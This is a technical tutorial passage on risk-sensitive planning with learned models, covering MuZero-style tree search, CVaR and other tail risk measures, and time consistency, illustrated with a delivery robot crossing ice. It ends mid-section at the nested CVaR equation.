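# Risk-sensitive planning with learned models: using return distributions to steer search away from rare catastrophes

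## Background: how an agent plans with a model it has learned

Risk-sensitive planning belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from experience to act well over time. Most planning methods rank plans by their average result. Risk-sensitive methods also consider how results spread around the average, especially at the bad end, because a plan with an excellent average can still carry a small chance of disaster. The problem is harder when the agent has no simulator of its surroundings and must plan with a model it has learned. MuZero, the best-known planner that uses a learned model, ranks actions by their average result. A DeepMind group released it as a preprint in 2019 and as a journal article in 2020.

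### A small route-finding task

A delivery robot has to bring a parcel from a depot to a customer across a frozen canal. Taking the road over the bridge takes three moves, and crossing the ice takes two. Delivery earns 10 points. The ice breaks in 1 crossing out of 100, and losing the robot subtracts 90 points.

The standard way to write down such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five ingredients:

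- states: the depot, two stretches of road, the ice, the customer's door, the bottom of the canal;
- actions: at the depot, "road" or "ice";
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after an action;
- rewards, the points that each move earns or costs;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the strength of the ice depended on last night's temperature, that temperature would have to be part of the state.

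A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. One run of the policy from start to finish is a trajectory, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt (2023), in *Beyond Games*, a review of tree search guided by neural networks, use "return" for the average of this sum. In work on risk, "return" has to mean the sum itself, which differs from one trajectory to the next. The average is called the value. $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on.

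With $\gamma = 0.9$ the robot faces these returns:

| Route | What happens | Probability | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | delivery on the third move | 1 | 0, 0, 10 | 8.1 |
| Ice | delivery on the second move | 0.99 | 0, 10 | 9.0 |
| Ice | the ice breaks | 0.01 | 0, −90 | −81 |

The average for the ice is 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 81 = 8.1, the same as for the road. A risk-neutral agent, which judges a policy only by its average return, is therefore indifferent between the two. If the penalty for losing the robot were 80 points instead of 90, the average for the ice would rise to 8.19 and the agent would take the ice every time.

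### Searching a tree of possible futures

One can work out the averages by hand for two routes but not for chess, where Monte Carlo tree search estimates them by repeated simulation. The search builds a tree whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions, and each simulation has four phases.

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, which is the agent's present state, the search picks one action after another until it reaches the edge of the tree built so far.
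2. *Expansion.* It adds one or more new nodes there.
3. *Evaluation.* It estimates how good the new position is. The classic method plays on to the end, often with random moves, and records the result.
4. *Backup.* It carries the result up the path it came by, and updates the visit count and the average result of every action on that path.

Selection has to strike a balance. A search that always follows the action with the best average so far may never find out that another one is better, and a search that tries everything equally wastes most of its budget. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, took a solution in 2006 from bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses again and again among slot machines with unknown payouts. Their algorithm, UCT, picks the action with the highest value of

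$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the action so far, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried it, $N(s)$ counts visits to the state, and $c$ sets the weight of exploration. Take results between 0 and 1, for which the usual choice is $c = 1/\sqrt{2}$, and suppose that after 100 visits one action has an average of 0.6 over 90 tries and another has 0.5 over 10. Their scores are 0.76 and 0.98, so the search tries the weaker-looking action next. As its count grows its bonus shrinks, and a truly worse action soon drops out of favour.

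When the search budget runs out, the agent takes an action, usually one with many visits, and starts a new search from the resulting state. Kemmerling and colleagues contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains in advance and then needs almost no computation to act. Plain tree search needs no training and does all its computation when choosing an action.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, combines tree search with a neural network. For each new node, the network outputs a value estimate, which replaces random play to the end of the game, and a prior probability for every action, which steers selection towards plausible moves. AlphaZero still needs the rules of the game to compute which position follows a move.

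### MuZero: search inside a learned model

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed that requirement. MuZero has three learned parts:

| Part | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Representation network $h$ | past observations (for Atari games, the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions) | a starting latent state $s^0$ |
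| Dynamics network $g$ | a latent state $s^{k-1}$ and a candidate action $a^k$ | the predicted reward $r^k$ and the next latent state $s^k$ |
| Prediction network $f$ | a latent state $s^k$ | action probabilities $\mathbf{p}^k$ and a value $v^k$ |

The latent state, which the paper calls the "hidden state", is a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. Training only requires it to support good predictions of rewards, values and policies, an idea the literature calls value equivalence. It doesn't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen.

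The search then runs entirely on latent states. The representation network encodes the real observations once, at the root. Each simulation walks down the tree by a relative of the UCT rule:

$$a^k = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} \left( c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2} \right) \right]$$

$P(s,a)$ is the prior from the prediction network. The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19652$, so after 800 simulations the logarithm adds only about 0.04 to $c_1$, and exploration depends mainly on the prior divided by the visit count. Because rewards can have any scale, MuZero first rescales $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values in the current tree. At the end of the path, the search calls the dynamics and prediction networks once each, adds a node, and backs up the predicted rewards plus the discounted value of the new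 node.

Training turns the results of the search into lessons for the networks. The agent plays, and stores its trajectories together with what each search concluded. A training step takes a stretch of stored play, encodes its first observations, and applies the dynamics network five times with the actions that the agent really took. At each step it compares three predictions with three targets:

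- the reward, with the reward that the environment paid;
- the policy, with the search's own policy at that moment, which is proportional to the visits each action received at the root;
- the value, with $z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$, that is, $n$ observed rewards $u$ plus the value $\nu$ that a later search estimated for the rest. In board games the target is simply the final result.

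The loss is the sum of the three errors over the steps, plus a small penalty on large network weights. Search results are usually better than the network's own guesses, so the network learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts from better guesses.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, without being given the rules. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2041% of a human tester's, compared with 1921% for R2D2, the strongest earlier method. In Go, MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but it still played as well as it would have with a perfect simulator when it searched for 10 seconds. In Atari, more search stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model was less accurate in Atari than in Go.

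In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues tested where the benefit of MuZero's search comes from by switching it on and off separately for computing training targets, gathering data and acting in the final test. They found that search contributes most during learning, and that planning just two steps ahead worked surprisingly well, even in Go. The role of search in learning matters for making MuZero cautious. If the search ranks actions by their average return, the policy network learns to do so too, and a safety rule applied only at the final choice will work with candidates already shaped by those averages.

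### Gumbel MuZero: choosing well from few simulations

MuZero's exploration relies partly on heuristics, and it can fail when the search has fewer simulations than there are actions. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which searching only the most probable actions is worse than sampling from the policy network without search. Three actions have values 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling from the network yields 0.2 on average, while a search that examines the two most probable actions and takes the better one yields 0.

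Their remedy, Gumbel MuZero, changes the choice at the root:

1. For each action, draw a random number $g(a)$ from the Gumbel distribution and add it to the network's logit, the unnormalised logarithm of the action's probability. The $m$ actions with the highest sums are a random sample from the policy without repeats.
2. Divide the simulations equally over $\log_2 m$ rounds. In each round, visit all remaining actions equally often, then discard the half with the lower scores $g(a) + \text{logits}(a) + \sigma(\hat q(a))$. Here $\hat q(a)$ is the average result of the action so far, and $\sigma$ is an increasing function that gives this average more weight as visits accumulate.
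3. Play the action that survives.

Gumbel MuZero discards half of the remaining actions after each round of simulations, a procedure called Sequential Halving. With 200 simulations and 16 sampled actions, it runs four rounds of 50 simulations, reducing the actions from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the action values are correct, the chosen action has an average return at least as high as that of an action drawn from the policy network. Instead of learning from visit counts, as in MuZero, the network learns from a policy that raises or lowers each logit according to the action's estimated value. Actions the search never visited get a neutral estimate. *RiskZero*, a later relative of MuZero, builds on this form of search but steers it away from rare severe outcomes.

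Researchers are still extending the MuZero family. *RobustZero* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes MuZero-type planners as ready for real-world decisions but vulnerable to noisy sensors and malicious interference. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) extends Gumbel search from discrete moves, where search has had its main successes, to the joints of simulated robots. The main alternative among learned-model methods is the Dreamer line. *LaLa-World* (2026), in its survey of the field, explains that Dreamer methods use the model to train a policy on imagined trajectories, without tree search.

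### Where the average enters

MuZero keeps five numbers for each action at a node: the visit count, the prior, the predicted reward, a pointer to the next latent state, and one mean value. After every simulation that passes through, the backup folds the new estimate $G$ into that mean:

$$Q \leftarrow \frac{N \cdot Q + G}{N + 1}$$

Storing only the mean discards the individual estimates. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loss with an action that always returns 5 and another that returns 10 or 0 with equal chance. Both have a stored value of 5. A measure of the bad tail such as CVaR, the average of the worst fraction of returns, would distinguish them, but it can't be computed from the mean.

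MuZero averages over outcomes even before the backup. Suppose the delivery robot has trained a MuZero model on a great many winter deliveries. Once the robot is on the ice, the next reward is 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and −90 in the other. A perfectly trained value prediction is 9.0, the number with the smallest average squared error against those targets. One move along the road, the value is also 9.0, because a delivery worth 10 is two moves away. Both actions back up 0.9 × 9.0 = 8.1 to the root. Searching deeper won't help, because MuZero's dynamics network is deterministic and produces a single next latent state for each action. The tree has no branch in which the ice breaks, and the next predicted reward on the ice is again 9.0, which no real crossing gives. Stochastic MuZero, one of the variants that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists, adds branches for chance events,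 but branches alone don't make a planner cautious if the backup averages over them.

Planning with only the mean return caused no trouble in Go because a game ends in either a win or a loss, scored +1 or −1, so the mean determines the probability of each. For example, a mean of 0.6 corresponds to an 80% chance of winning. When returns can take three or more values, the mean no longer determines the whole distribution, and two actions with the same mean can have very different worst cases.

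### Randomness in the world and ignorance about it

The ice breaks once in a hundred crossings no matter how well the robot knows the canal, because the environment itself is random (aleatoric uncertainty). The robot may also not know whether the rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. This is model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and further experience reduces it. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023) treats both as sources of risk that a planner has to handle.

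Environment randomness and the agent's ignorance call for different remedies. To handle randomness, the planner can keep the whole distribution of returns and look at its lower end. But this distribution normally describes only the randomness in the environment. *Weight a moment* (Zaghw, Dayan and Antonov, 2026) makes this point about distributional reinforcement learning, the methods that learn return distributions, and uses Bayesian methods to represent the agent's ignorance as well.

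Suppose the robot has crossed the ice 20 times without an accident. The probability of such a run is 82% if the ice breaks on 1% of crossings, and still 12% if it breaks on 10%, so the record can't rule out the higher rate. But all 20 crossings returned 9.0, so a model fitted closely to them learns a return distribution with no lower tail. Even a planner that considers only the worst case will then choose the ice, with a return of 9.0, over the road, with 8.1.

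## CVaR and other measures of a bad tail

A planner needs a risk measure, a rule that turns a return distribution into one number, to rank plans by more than their average return. Suppose the delivery robot has two new routes. The safe route always returns 8. The fast route returns 10 with probability 0.98 and −60 with probability 0.02. A risk-neutral robot takes the fast route because its average return is higher, at 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 60 = 8.6. Below, $X$ is the return of a whole trip as seen from the start, and each measure is applied to it once (static risk).

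### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Value-at-risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is a quantile, the smallest value that the return stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \min\{x : P(X \le x) \ge \alpha\}$$

An accident on the fast route has a probability of 2%, which is less than 5%, so the 5% quantile is 10 and would stay 10 even if an accident took away 60,000 points. The fast route therefore ranks higher by VaR, as it does by the mean. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) describes the same problem in finance, where some option positions carry a very small chance of an extremely high loss that VaR may not reflect at all.

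Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst $\alpha$ fraction of returns. Out of 100 typical trips on the fast route, the worst five are two accidents and three ordinary deliveries, so CVaR at 5% is (2 × (−60) + 3 × 10) / 5 = −18. The safe route is much better by this measure, with a CVaR of 8.

Conventions for CVaR vary. Finance papers mostly measure losses, so a high CVaR is bad. Many of them also use $\alpha$ for the confidence level, such as 0.95, while others use it for the tail probability, 0.05. CVaR is also called "expected shortfall".

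### Three ways to write CVaR

**An average of quantiles.** With $q_u$ for the quantile at level $u$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(X)\,du$$

On the fast route $q_u$ is −60 up to $u = 0.02$ and 10 from there on, which again gives −18. This form suits a planner that already holds a return distribution. If a network outputs 100 evenly spaced quantiles, CVaR at 5% is the mean of the lowest five. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, also prove that the average of the worst $\alpha$ fraction of a sample converges to CVaR as the sample grows. A sample quantile may never converge. For example, at exactly $\alpha = 0.02$, the estimate for the fast route keeps jumping between −60 and 10, depending on whether slightly more or fewer than 2% of the sampled trips ended in an accident.

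A common shortcut for computing CVaR is to average all returns at or below the quantile. This is exact for continuous distributions but can be far off for discrete ones. On the fast route, the 5% quantile is 10 and no return exceeds 10, so the shortcut averages every return and gives the plain mean, 8.6. The correct calculation counts only 3 of the 98 percentage points of ordinary deliveries. The shortcut also jumps from −60 at $\alpha = 0.02$ to 8.6 at $\alpha = 0.0201$, while the true CVaR moves only from −60 to about −59.7.

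**A maximisation.** Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, found a form that makes CVaR much easier to optimise. They minimise because they work with losses; for returns the formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_t \left\{ t - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(t - X,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

The formula takes a target $t$ and subtracts $1/\alpha$ times the average shortfall below it. For the fast route with $t = 10$, only accidents fall short, by 70 points, so the average shortfall is 1.4 and the result is 10 − 20 × 1.4 = −18. A target of 8 gives −19.2 and a target of 12 gives −56. The target with the highest result is the VaR, and that result is the CVaR, so one calculation gives both.

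For any fixed $t$, only an ordinary average remains to be computed, so methods built for averages can improve the policy if they keep track of the rewards collected so far. In a follow-up on general loss distributions, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) extended CVaR to discrete outcomes such as samples and scenarios, and used linear programming for large problems. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) notes that the formula, unlike the shortcut, does not assume continuity.

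**A worst permitted reweighting.** CVaR is also the lowest average return that an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities within limits:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{\xi}\; E[\xi X] \quad \text{with} \quad 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \quad E[\xi] = 1$$

The weight $\xi$ multiplies the probability of each outcome. *Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that the limit on $\xi$ lets the probability of any outcome grow by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha$ = 5% the factor is 20, so the adversary can raise the accident rate from 0.02 to 0.4, and the average becomes 0.4 × (−60) + 0.6 × 10 = −18.

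This form connects risk to robustness. A robot that maximises CVaR at 5% also maximises its average return under the worst-case error in its model's probabilities, provided the model underestimates no probability by more than a factor of 20. If the model assigns an accident zero probability, multiplying by any factor leaves it at zero, so no value of $\alpha$ makes the robot account for that accident.

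### Choosing α

For any $\alpha$ of at least 0.02, the CVaR of the fast route is

$$\frac{0.02 \times (-60) + (\alpha - 0.02) \times 10}{\alpha} = 10 - \frac{1.4}{\alpha}$$

The fast route's CVaR equals 8 at $\alpha = 0.7$. Above that level the robot takes the fast route and below it the safe one, so even very mild caution changes the decision. In the reweighting form, $\alpha = 0.7$ raises the accident rate from 0.02 to 0.02 / 0.7 = 1/35, or about 0.0286, which lowers the fast route's average to 8.

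Now make the accident rarer, with probability 0.0001 and the same loss. The formula becomes $10 - 0.007/\alpha$ for $\alpha$ of at least 0.0001, and the picture changes completely:

| α | Fast route, accident probability 0.02 | Fast route, accident probability 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain mean) | 8.6 | 9.993 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 9.99 |
| 0.05 | −18 | 9.86 |
| 0.01 | −60 | 9.3 |
| 0.0035 | −60 | 8 |
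| 0.001 | −60 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | −60 | −60 |

With CVaR at 5%, the robot now accepts the fast route, which scores 9.86. The worst 5% of trips consists almost entirely of successful deliveries, which reduce the accident's effect on the average. The robot would reject the route only if $\alpha$ were below 0.0035.

More generally, let $p$ be the probability of the disaster, $d$ the return when it happens, $b$ the return when it doesn't, and $s$ the return of the safe alternative, with $d < s < b$. CVaR rejects the gamble when

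$$\alpha < p\,\frac{b - d}{b - s}$$

Whether a given $\alpha$ is cautious therefore depends on how likely the feared event is, how bad it is, and how much the planner gains by running the risk. If an accident with probability 0.0001 has a return of −6,000 instead of −60, the threshold rises from 0.0035 to about 0.3, and a planner using CVaR at 5% scores the route at about −2 and rejects it.

If −60 accurately reflects the loss of the robot, it is reasonable to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing it for an extra 2 points per trip, and a fleet that makes 50,000 trips a year should expect to replace five robots. If the accident kills someone, the customary 5% level gives no protection, and the designer has to change the loss, lower $\alpha$ or forbid the route. Lowering $\alpha$ requires more simulated trips, because at $\alpha = 0.0035$ only 35 of every 10,000 trips enter the tail average,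 and on average only one of those is an accident.

### Four axioms of coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". Written for a measure $\rho$ of returns, where higher is better, they are:

- **Monotonicity:** if $X$ is at least as good as $Y$ in every case, then $\rho(X) \ge \rho(Y)$. This excludes the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Take a route that returns 8 with probability 0.9 and 18 otherwise. It is never worse than the safe route, but its mean is 9 and its standard deviation 3, so "mean minus standard deviation" scores it at 6, below 8.
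- **Translation invariance:** $\rho(X + a) = \rho(X) + a$ for a constant $a$. A sure bonus raises the score by exactly the bonus. This excludes the standard deviation on its own, which measures only spread and doesn't change when every outcome improves by the same amount.
- **Positive homogeneity:** $\rho(\lambda X) = \lambda\rho(X)$ for $\lambda > 0$. Switching the rewards from euros to cents must not change any decision. This excludes entropic risk, defined below.
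- **Superadditivity:** $\rho(X + Y) \ge \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$. Combining two risks must not look worse than the two taken separately. (For losses the inequality turns round and the property is subadditivity.) This excludes VaR.

A variant of an example from Acerbi and Tasche shows how VaR fails. Two parcels each have a 3% chance of a 100-point loss, and the two losses never happen together. At the 5% level, each parcel has a VaR of 0. Together they have a 6% chance of a loss, so their joint VaR is −100. CVaR is −60 for each parcel and −100 for the pair, which is higher than the sum of −120. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR satisfies all four axioms for every distribution. For a planner, superadditivity means that the sum of the CVaRs of a trip's separate stages is never higher than the CVaR of the whole trip.

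Other risk measures share CVaR's reweighting form. *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (2021) cites the general theorem that a risk measure is coherent exactly when it is the worst average over some fixed set of reweighted probabilities. Choosing a coherent measure therefore means choosing which errors in the probabilities to guard against.

Not everyone accepts the last two axioms. Losing ten robots in one day may be more than ten times as bad as losing one if the company then has to stop deliveries. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (2021) gives this kind of nonlinear growth as a reason to use the broader class of convex measures, which replace homogeneity and subadditivity with the weaker requirement of convexity. In the reweighting form, convex measures can penalize each distortion of the probabilities instead of only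 allowing or forbidding it.

### Spectral measures: keeping the rest of the distribution in view

CVaR ignores everything above the tail. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the fast route scores −60, and it would still score −60 if an ordinary delivery returned 1 instead of 10. Spectral measures, which go back to *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, avoid this by weighting all the quantiles:

$$\rho_\phi(X) = \int_0^1 \phi(u)\,q_u(X)\,du$$

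The weight function $\phi$ is nonnegative and integrates to 1. It never increases with $u$, so worse outcomes count at least as much as better ones. Setting $\phi = 1$ gives the mean, and setting $\phi(u) = 1/\alpha$ for $u \le \alpha$ and zero otherwise gives CVaR. Every spectral measure is coherent.

Researchers also describe these measures as distortions. Each measure is the mean of a distorted distribution, in which $g(F(x))$ replaces the cumulative probability $F(x)$, with $g(u) = \int_0^u \phi(v)\,dv$. A distortion measure can use any $g$ that increases from 0 to 1, but the measure of returns is coherent only if $g$ is concave. VaR is not coherent because its $g$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $\alpha$ and so is not concave.

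The simplest useful case mixes the mean with CVaR, as *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (2023) does at each step:

$$(1-\lambda)\,E[X] + \lambda\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, any $\lambda$ above about 0.023 is enough to reject the original fast route. A practical advantage is that when two plans have the same tail, the planner still picks the one that does the job better. Sarykalin and colleagues point out that CVaR depends heavily on the extreme tail, so if the model gets that part wrong, CVaR may do worse on new data than VaR, which ignores it. For such cases, they recommend spreading the weight over a mixture of CVaRs at several levels.

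### Entropic risk and entropic value-at-risk

Entropic risk puts the return through an exponential, so that bad outcomes dominate the average:

$$\rho_\beta(X) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln E\big[e^{-\beta X}\big], \qquad \beta > 0$$

As $\beta$ goes to 0, the measure approaches the mean, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches the worst possible return. The original fast route scores 7.99 at $\beta = 0.01$, slightly below the safe route, and −21.3 at $\beta = 0.1$.

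People choose entropic risk mainly for its algebra. The exponential of a sum is a product, so a planner can work backwards through a trajectory one reward at a time. The drawback is that the effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. At $\beta = 0.005$ the robot takes the fast route, which scores 8.33 against 8 for the safe one. When all the rewards are doubled, the fast route scores 15.99 against 16, so the robot switches to the safe one. This is useful if larger stakes call for more caution, but it is a bug if somebody has only changed the units. It is also hard to tell what $\beta = 0.005$ means without working through examples, whereas $\alpha$ is a fraction of outcomes.

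Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) brings back $\alpha$ and removes the dependence on scale by optimising over $\beta$:

$$\text{EVaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup_{\beta > 0} \left\{ -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln E\big[e^{-\beta X}\big] + \frac{\ln \alpha}{\beta} \right\}$$

EVaR is coherent, as *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) notes, and for returns it is never higher than CVaR at the same level. The two measures differ in how far they let an adversary reweight outcomes. CVaR caps the factor applied to each outcome's probability at $1/\alpha$, while EVaR caps the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far the reweighted distribution departs from the original, at $\ln(1/\alpha)$. Because EVaR limits only the total change, the adversary can use all of it on one rare event.

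For rare disasters the difference is large. With an accident probability of 0.0001, CVaR at 5% lets the adversary raise the rate to 0.002. EVaR at 5% lets it rise to about 0.4, a factor of almost 4,000. The safe route scores 8 under every measure below, so a score under 8 means rejection:

| Measure | Fast route, accident probability 0.02 | Fast route, accident probability 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.6 | 9.99 |
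| VaR at 5% | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR at 5% | −18 | 9.86 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 5% | −4.7 | 9.93 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | −21.3 | 8.96 |
| EVaR at 5% | −50.6 | −17.9 |
| Worst case | −60 | −60 |

Among the measures in the table, only EVaR and the worst case lead the planner to avoid the rare accident. EVaR suits a designer who worries about rare events and doubts the model's estimates of their probability. Its exponential form also reduces the computation needed for some calculations compared with CVaR, for example when the return is a sum of many independent parts. However, EVaR makes the planner very cautious about accidents even when the model has their probability right, and a single extreme return in the sample can dominate the score.

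### Planning for the worst case

As $\alpha$ goes to 0, CVaR approaches the lowest possible return. A planner that maximises this minimum needs no probabilities, which helps because the probabilities of rare events are the hardest to estimate from data. If the model includes every possible outcome, the minimum is also guaranteed on every trip, not just on average. The worst case is itself a coherent risk measure, and it suits situations in which no gain could make up for the loss.

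The worst-case criterion treats an accident with a probability of one in a trillion the same as one with a probability of one in two. Suppose the bridge on the safe route could also collapse, once in a billion trips, with the same loss of 60 points. Both routes now have a worst case of −60, so the criterion no longer favors the safe one. If the robot can stay in the depot for a return of 0, it will never deliver anything. CVaR with a small positive $\alpha$ avoids both problems. At $\alpha = 0.0001$, the safe route still scores about 8.

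Worst-case planning also depends on which outcomes the search samples. Suppose the planner estimates the minimum from simulated trips and the accident has a probability of 0.0001. With 100 simulations, it has about a 1% chance of sampling an accident, and otherwise it takes the fast route. With 10,000 simulations, the chance is 63%. The robot can therefore change its decision just because it had more time to compute, even though its model is the same.

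## Measuring risk over a whole trajectory

A risk measure applied at the start of a trajectory ranks complete plans, but an agent acts one step at a time and gains information along the way. If it maximises its average return, the plan that was best at the start stays best at every later step, a property called time consistency. CVaR lacks this property, so an agent that maximises it afresh at each step may abandon its original plan partway through.

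### Why planning backwards works for averages

Suppose the agent already knows the best average return $V(s')$ from every state that could come next. The best average from the present state then follows from the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big\}$$

A planner can therefore solve the last decision first and work back to the start, because the overall average is the average of the next states' averages (the tower property). Raising the average in one next state never lowers the total, so the planner can settle each later decision without looking at the rest of the tree. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) gives conditions under which the equation has a unique solution, achieved by a stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state). MuZero relies on the same recursion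 when it uses a new node's value to summarize everything below it.

CVaR lacks the tower property, so the CVaR at 5% in the present state can't be computed from the CVaR at 5% in each next state alone. The worst 5% of all trips may include 40% of the trips through one next state and none through another. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the usual Bellman equations fail whether the agent maximises or minimises CVaR.

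### A plan that reverses itself

Suppose an agent uses CVaR at $\alpha = 0.75$, with no discounting. Half the time it gets a reward of −10 and the trajectory ends. Otherwise it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble with equal chances of +12 and −5.

| | Sure 0 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Returns from the start | −10 (50%), 0 (50%) | −10 (50%), −5 (25%), 12 (25%) |
| CVaR from the start | (0.5 × (−10) + 0.25 × 0) / 0.75 = −6.67 | (0.5 × (−10) + 0.25 × (−5)) / 0.75 = −8.33 |
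| CVaR at the choice | 0 | (0.5 × (−5) + 0.25 × 12) / 0.75 = 0.67 |

From the start, the agent should plan to take the sure 0. Once it reaches the choice, however, the gamble scores higher. If it switches to the gamble, its policy has a CVaR of −8.33 from the start, compared with −6.67 if it had kept to the plan.

The reversal comes from using the same $\alpha$ at the start and at the choice. Out of 100 trajectories, the worst 75 include all 50 that end in −10 and only 25 of the 50 that reach the choice. An evaluation from the start therefore counts only the worse half of the outcomes at the choice. The matching level there is 0.5, at which the gamble scores −5.

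Reversals can also run the other way. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, describe an agent with $\alpha = 0.1$ that gets 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble. The gamble pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. From the start, planning to gamble has a CVaR of 0.7 and planning to take the sure 0 has a CVaR of 0. If the agent applies $\alpha = 0.1$ again at the choice, the gamble has a CVaR of −2, so the agent takes the sure 0 instead. The unlucky branch makes up the whole worst tenth of outcomes, so evaluating the choice consistently with the original plan requires $\alpha = 1$, which is the ordinary average.

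Static CVaR can also leave part of a plan undecided. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) gives an example with $\alpha = 0.5$ in which an agent has an even chance of landing in a state where it must take a loss of 1 at the next step. If it avoids that state, it can either take a loss of 0.5 for no benefit or lose nothing. With a discount factor of 0.4, both plans have a CVaR of −0.4, because the worst half of the trajectories are all ones that reach the bad state.

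### Keeping static CVaR by carrying a target

Bäuerle and Ott showed how to plan for static CVaR one step at a time. They start from the maximisation form of CVaR and move the choice of target $t$ to the outside:

$$\max_\pi \text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_t \left\{ t - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \min_\pi E\big[\max(t - G,\,0)\big] \right\}$$

For a fixed $t$, only the average shortfall remains to be minimised, so backward planning works again, provided the agent knows how much of the target remains. After a reward $r$, the remaining target is

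$$t' = \frac{t - r}{\gamma}$$

The agent adds this number to its state. Bäuerle and Ott, who work with costs instead of rewards, prove that the current state and the remaining target are all the agent needs from its history. Their proof that an optimal policy exists assumes bounded costs and some technical conditions on the actions and transitions.

In the reversal example, three targets give these results:

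| Target $t$ | Score if the agent takes the sure 0 | Score if it gambles |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8.33 | −8.33 |
| 0 | −6.67 | −8.33 |
| 12 | −10.67 | −8.33 |

The highest score, −6.67, comes from setting a target of 0 and choosing the sure 0. When the agent reaches the choice, its target is still 0. The gamble would fall short of that by 2.5 on average and the sure option wouldn't fall short at all, so the agent takes the sure 0 as planned. If it had started with the same target but collected 5 points on the way, its target at the choice would have been −5, and even the gamble couldn't have fallen short.

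Bäuerle and Ott interpret this as a form of time consistency. A decision-maker who expresses her caution as a target instead of a level $\alpha$ never reverses her plan, because the rest of the plan stays optimal for the updated target. She can reverse it only if she keeps $\alpha$ fixed and computes a new target at each step.

An agent that maximises static CVaR can become risk-neutral after enough bad luck. Once every possible outcome lies below the remaining target, minimising the average shortfall is the same as maximising the average return. If good luck has put every possible outcome above the target, the agent is indifferent between them.

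Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that adding the remaining target to the state also works for "optimized certainty equivalents", a family of risk measures that includes both CVaR and entropic risk. This takes more computation, because the remaining target can be any real number, so even a problem with ten states gains a continuous state variable.

### Nested CVaR: measuring risk at every step

Nested CVaR changes the objective so that backward planning works without extra memory. The planner replaces the average in the Bellman equation by CVaR:

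$$\rho(s) = \max_a\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\, r + \gamma\,\rho(s') \,\big]$$

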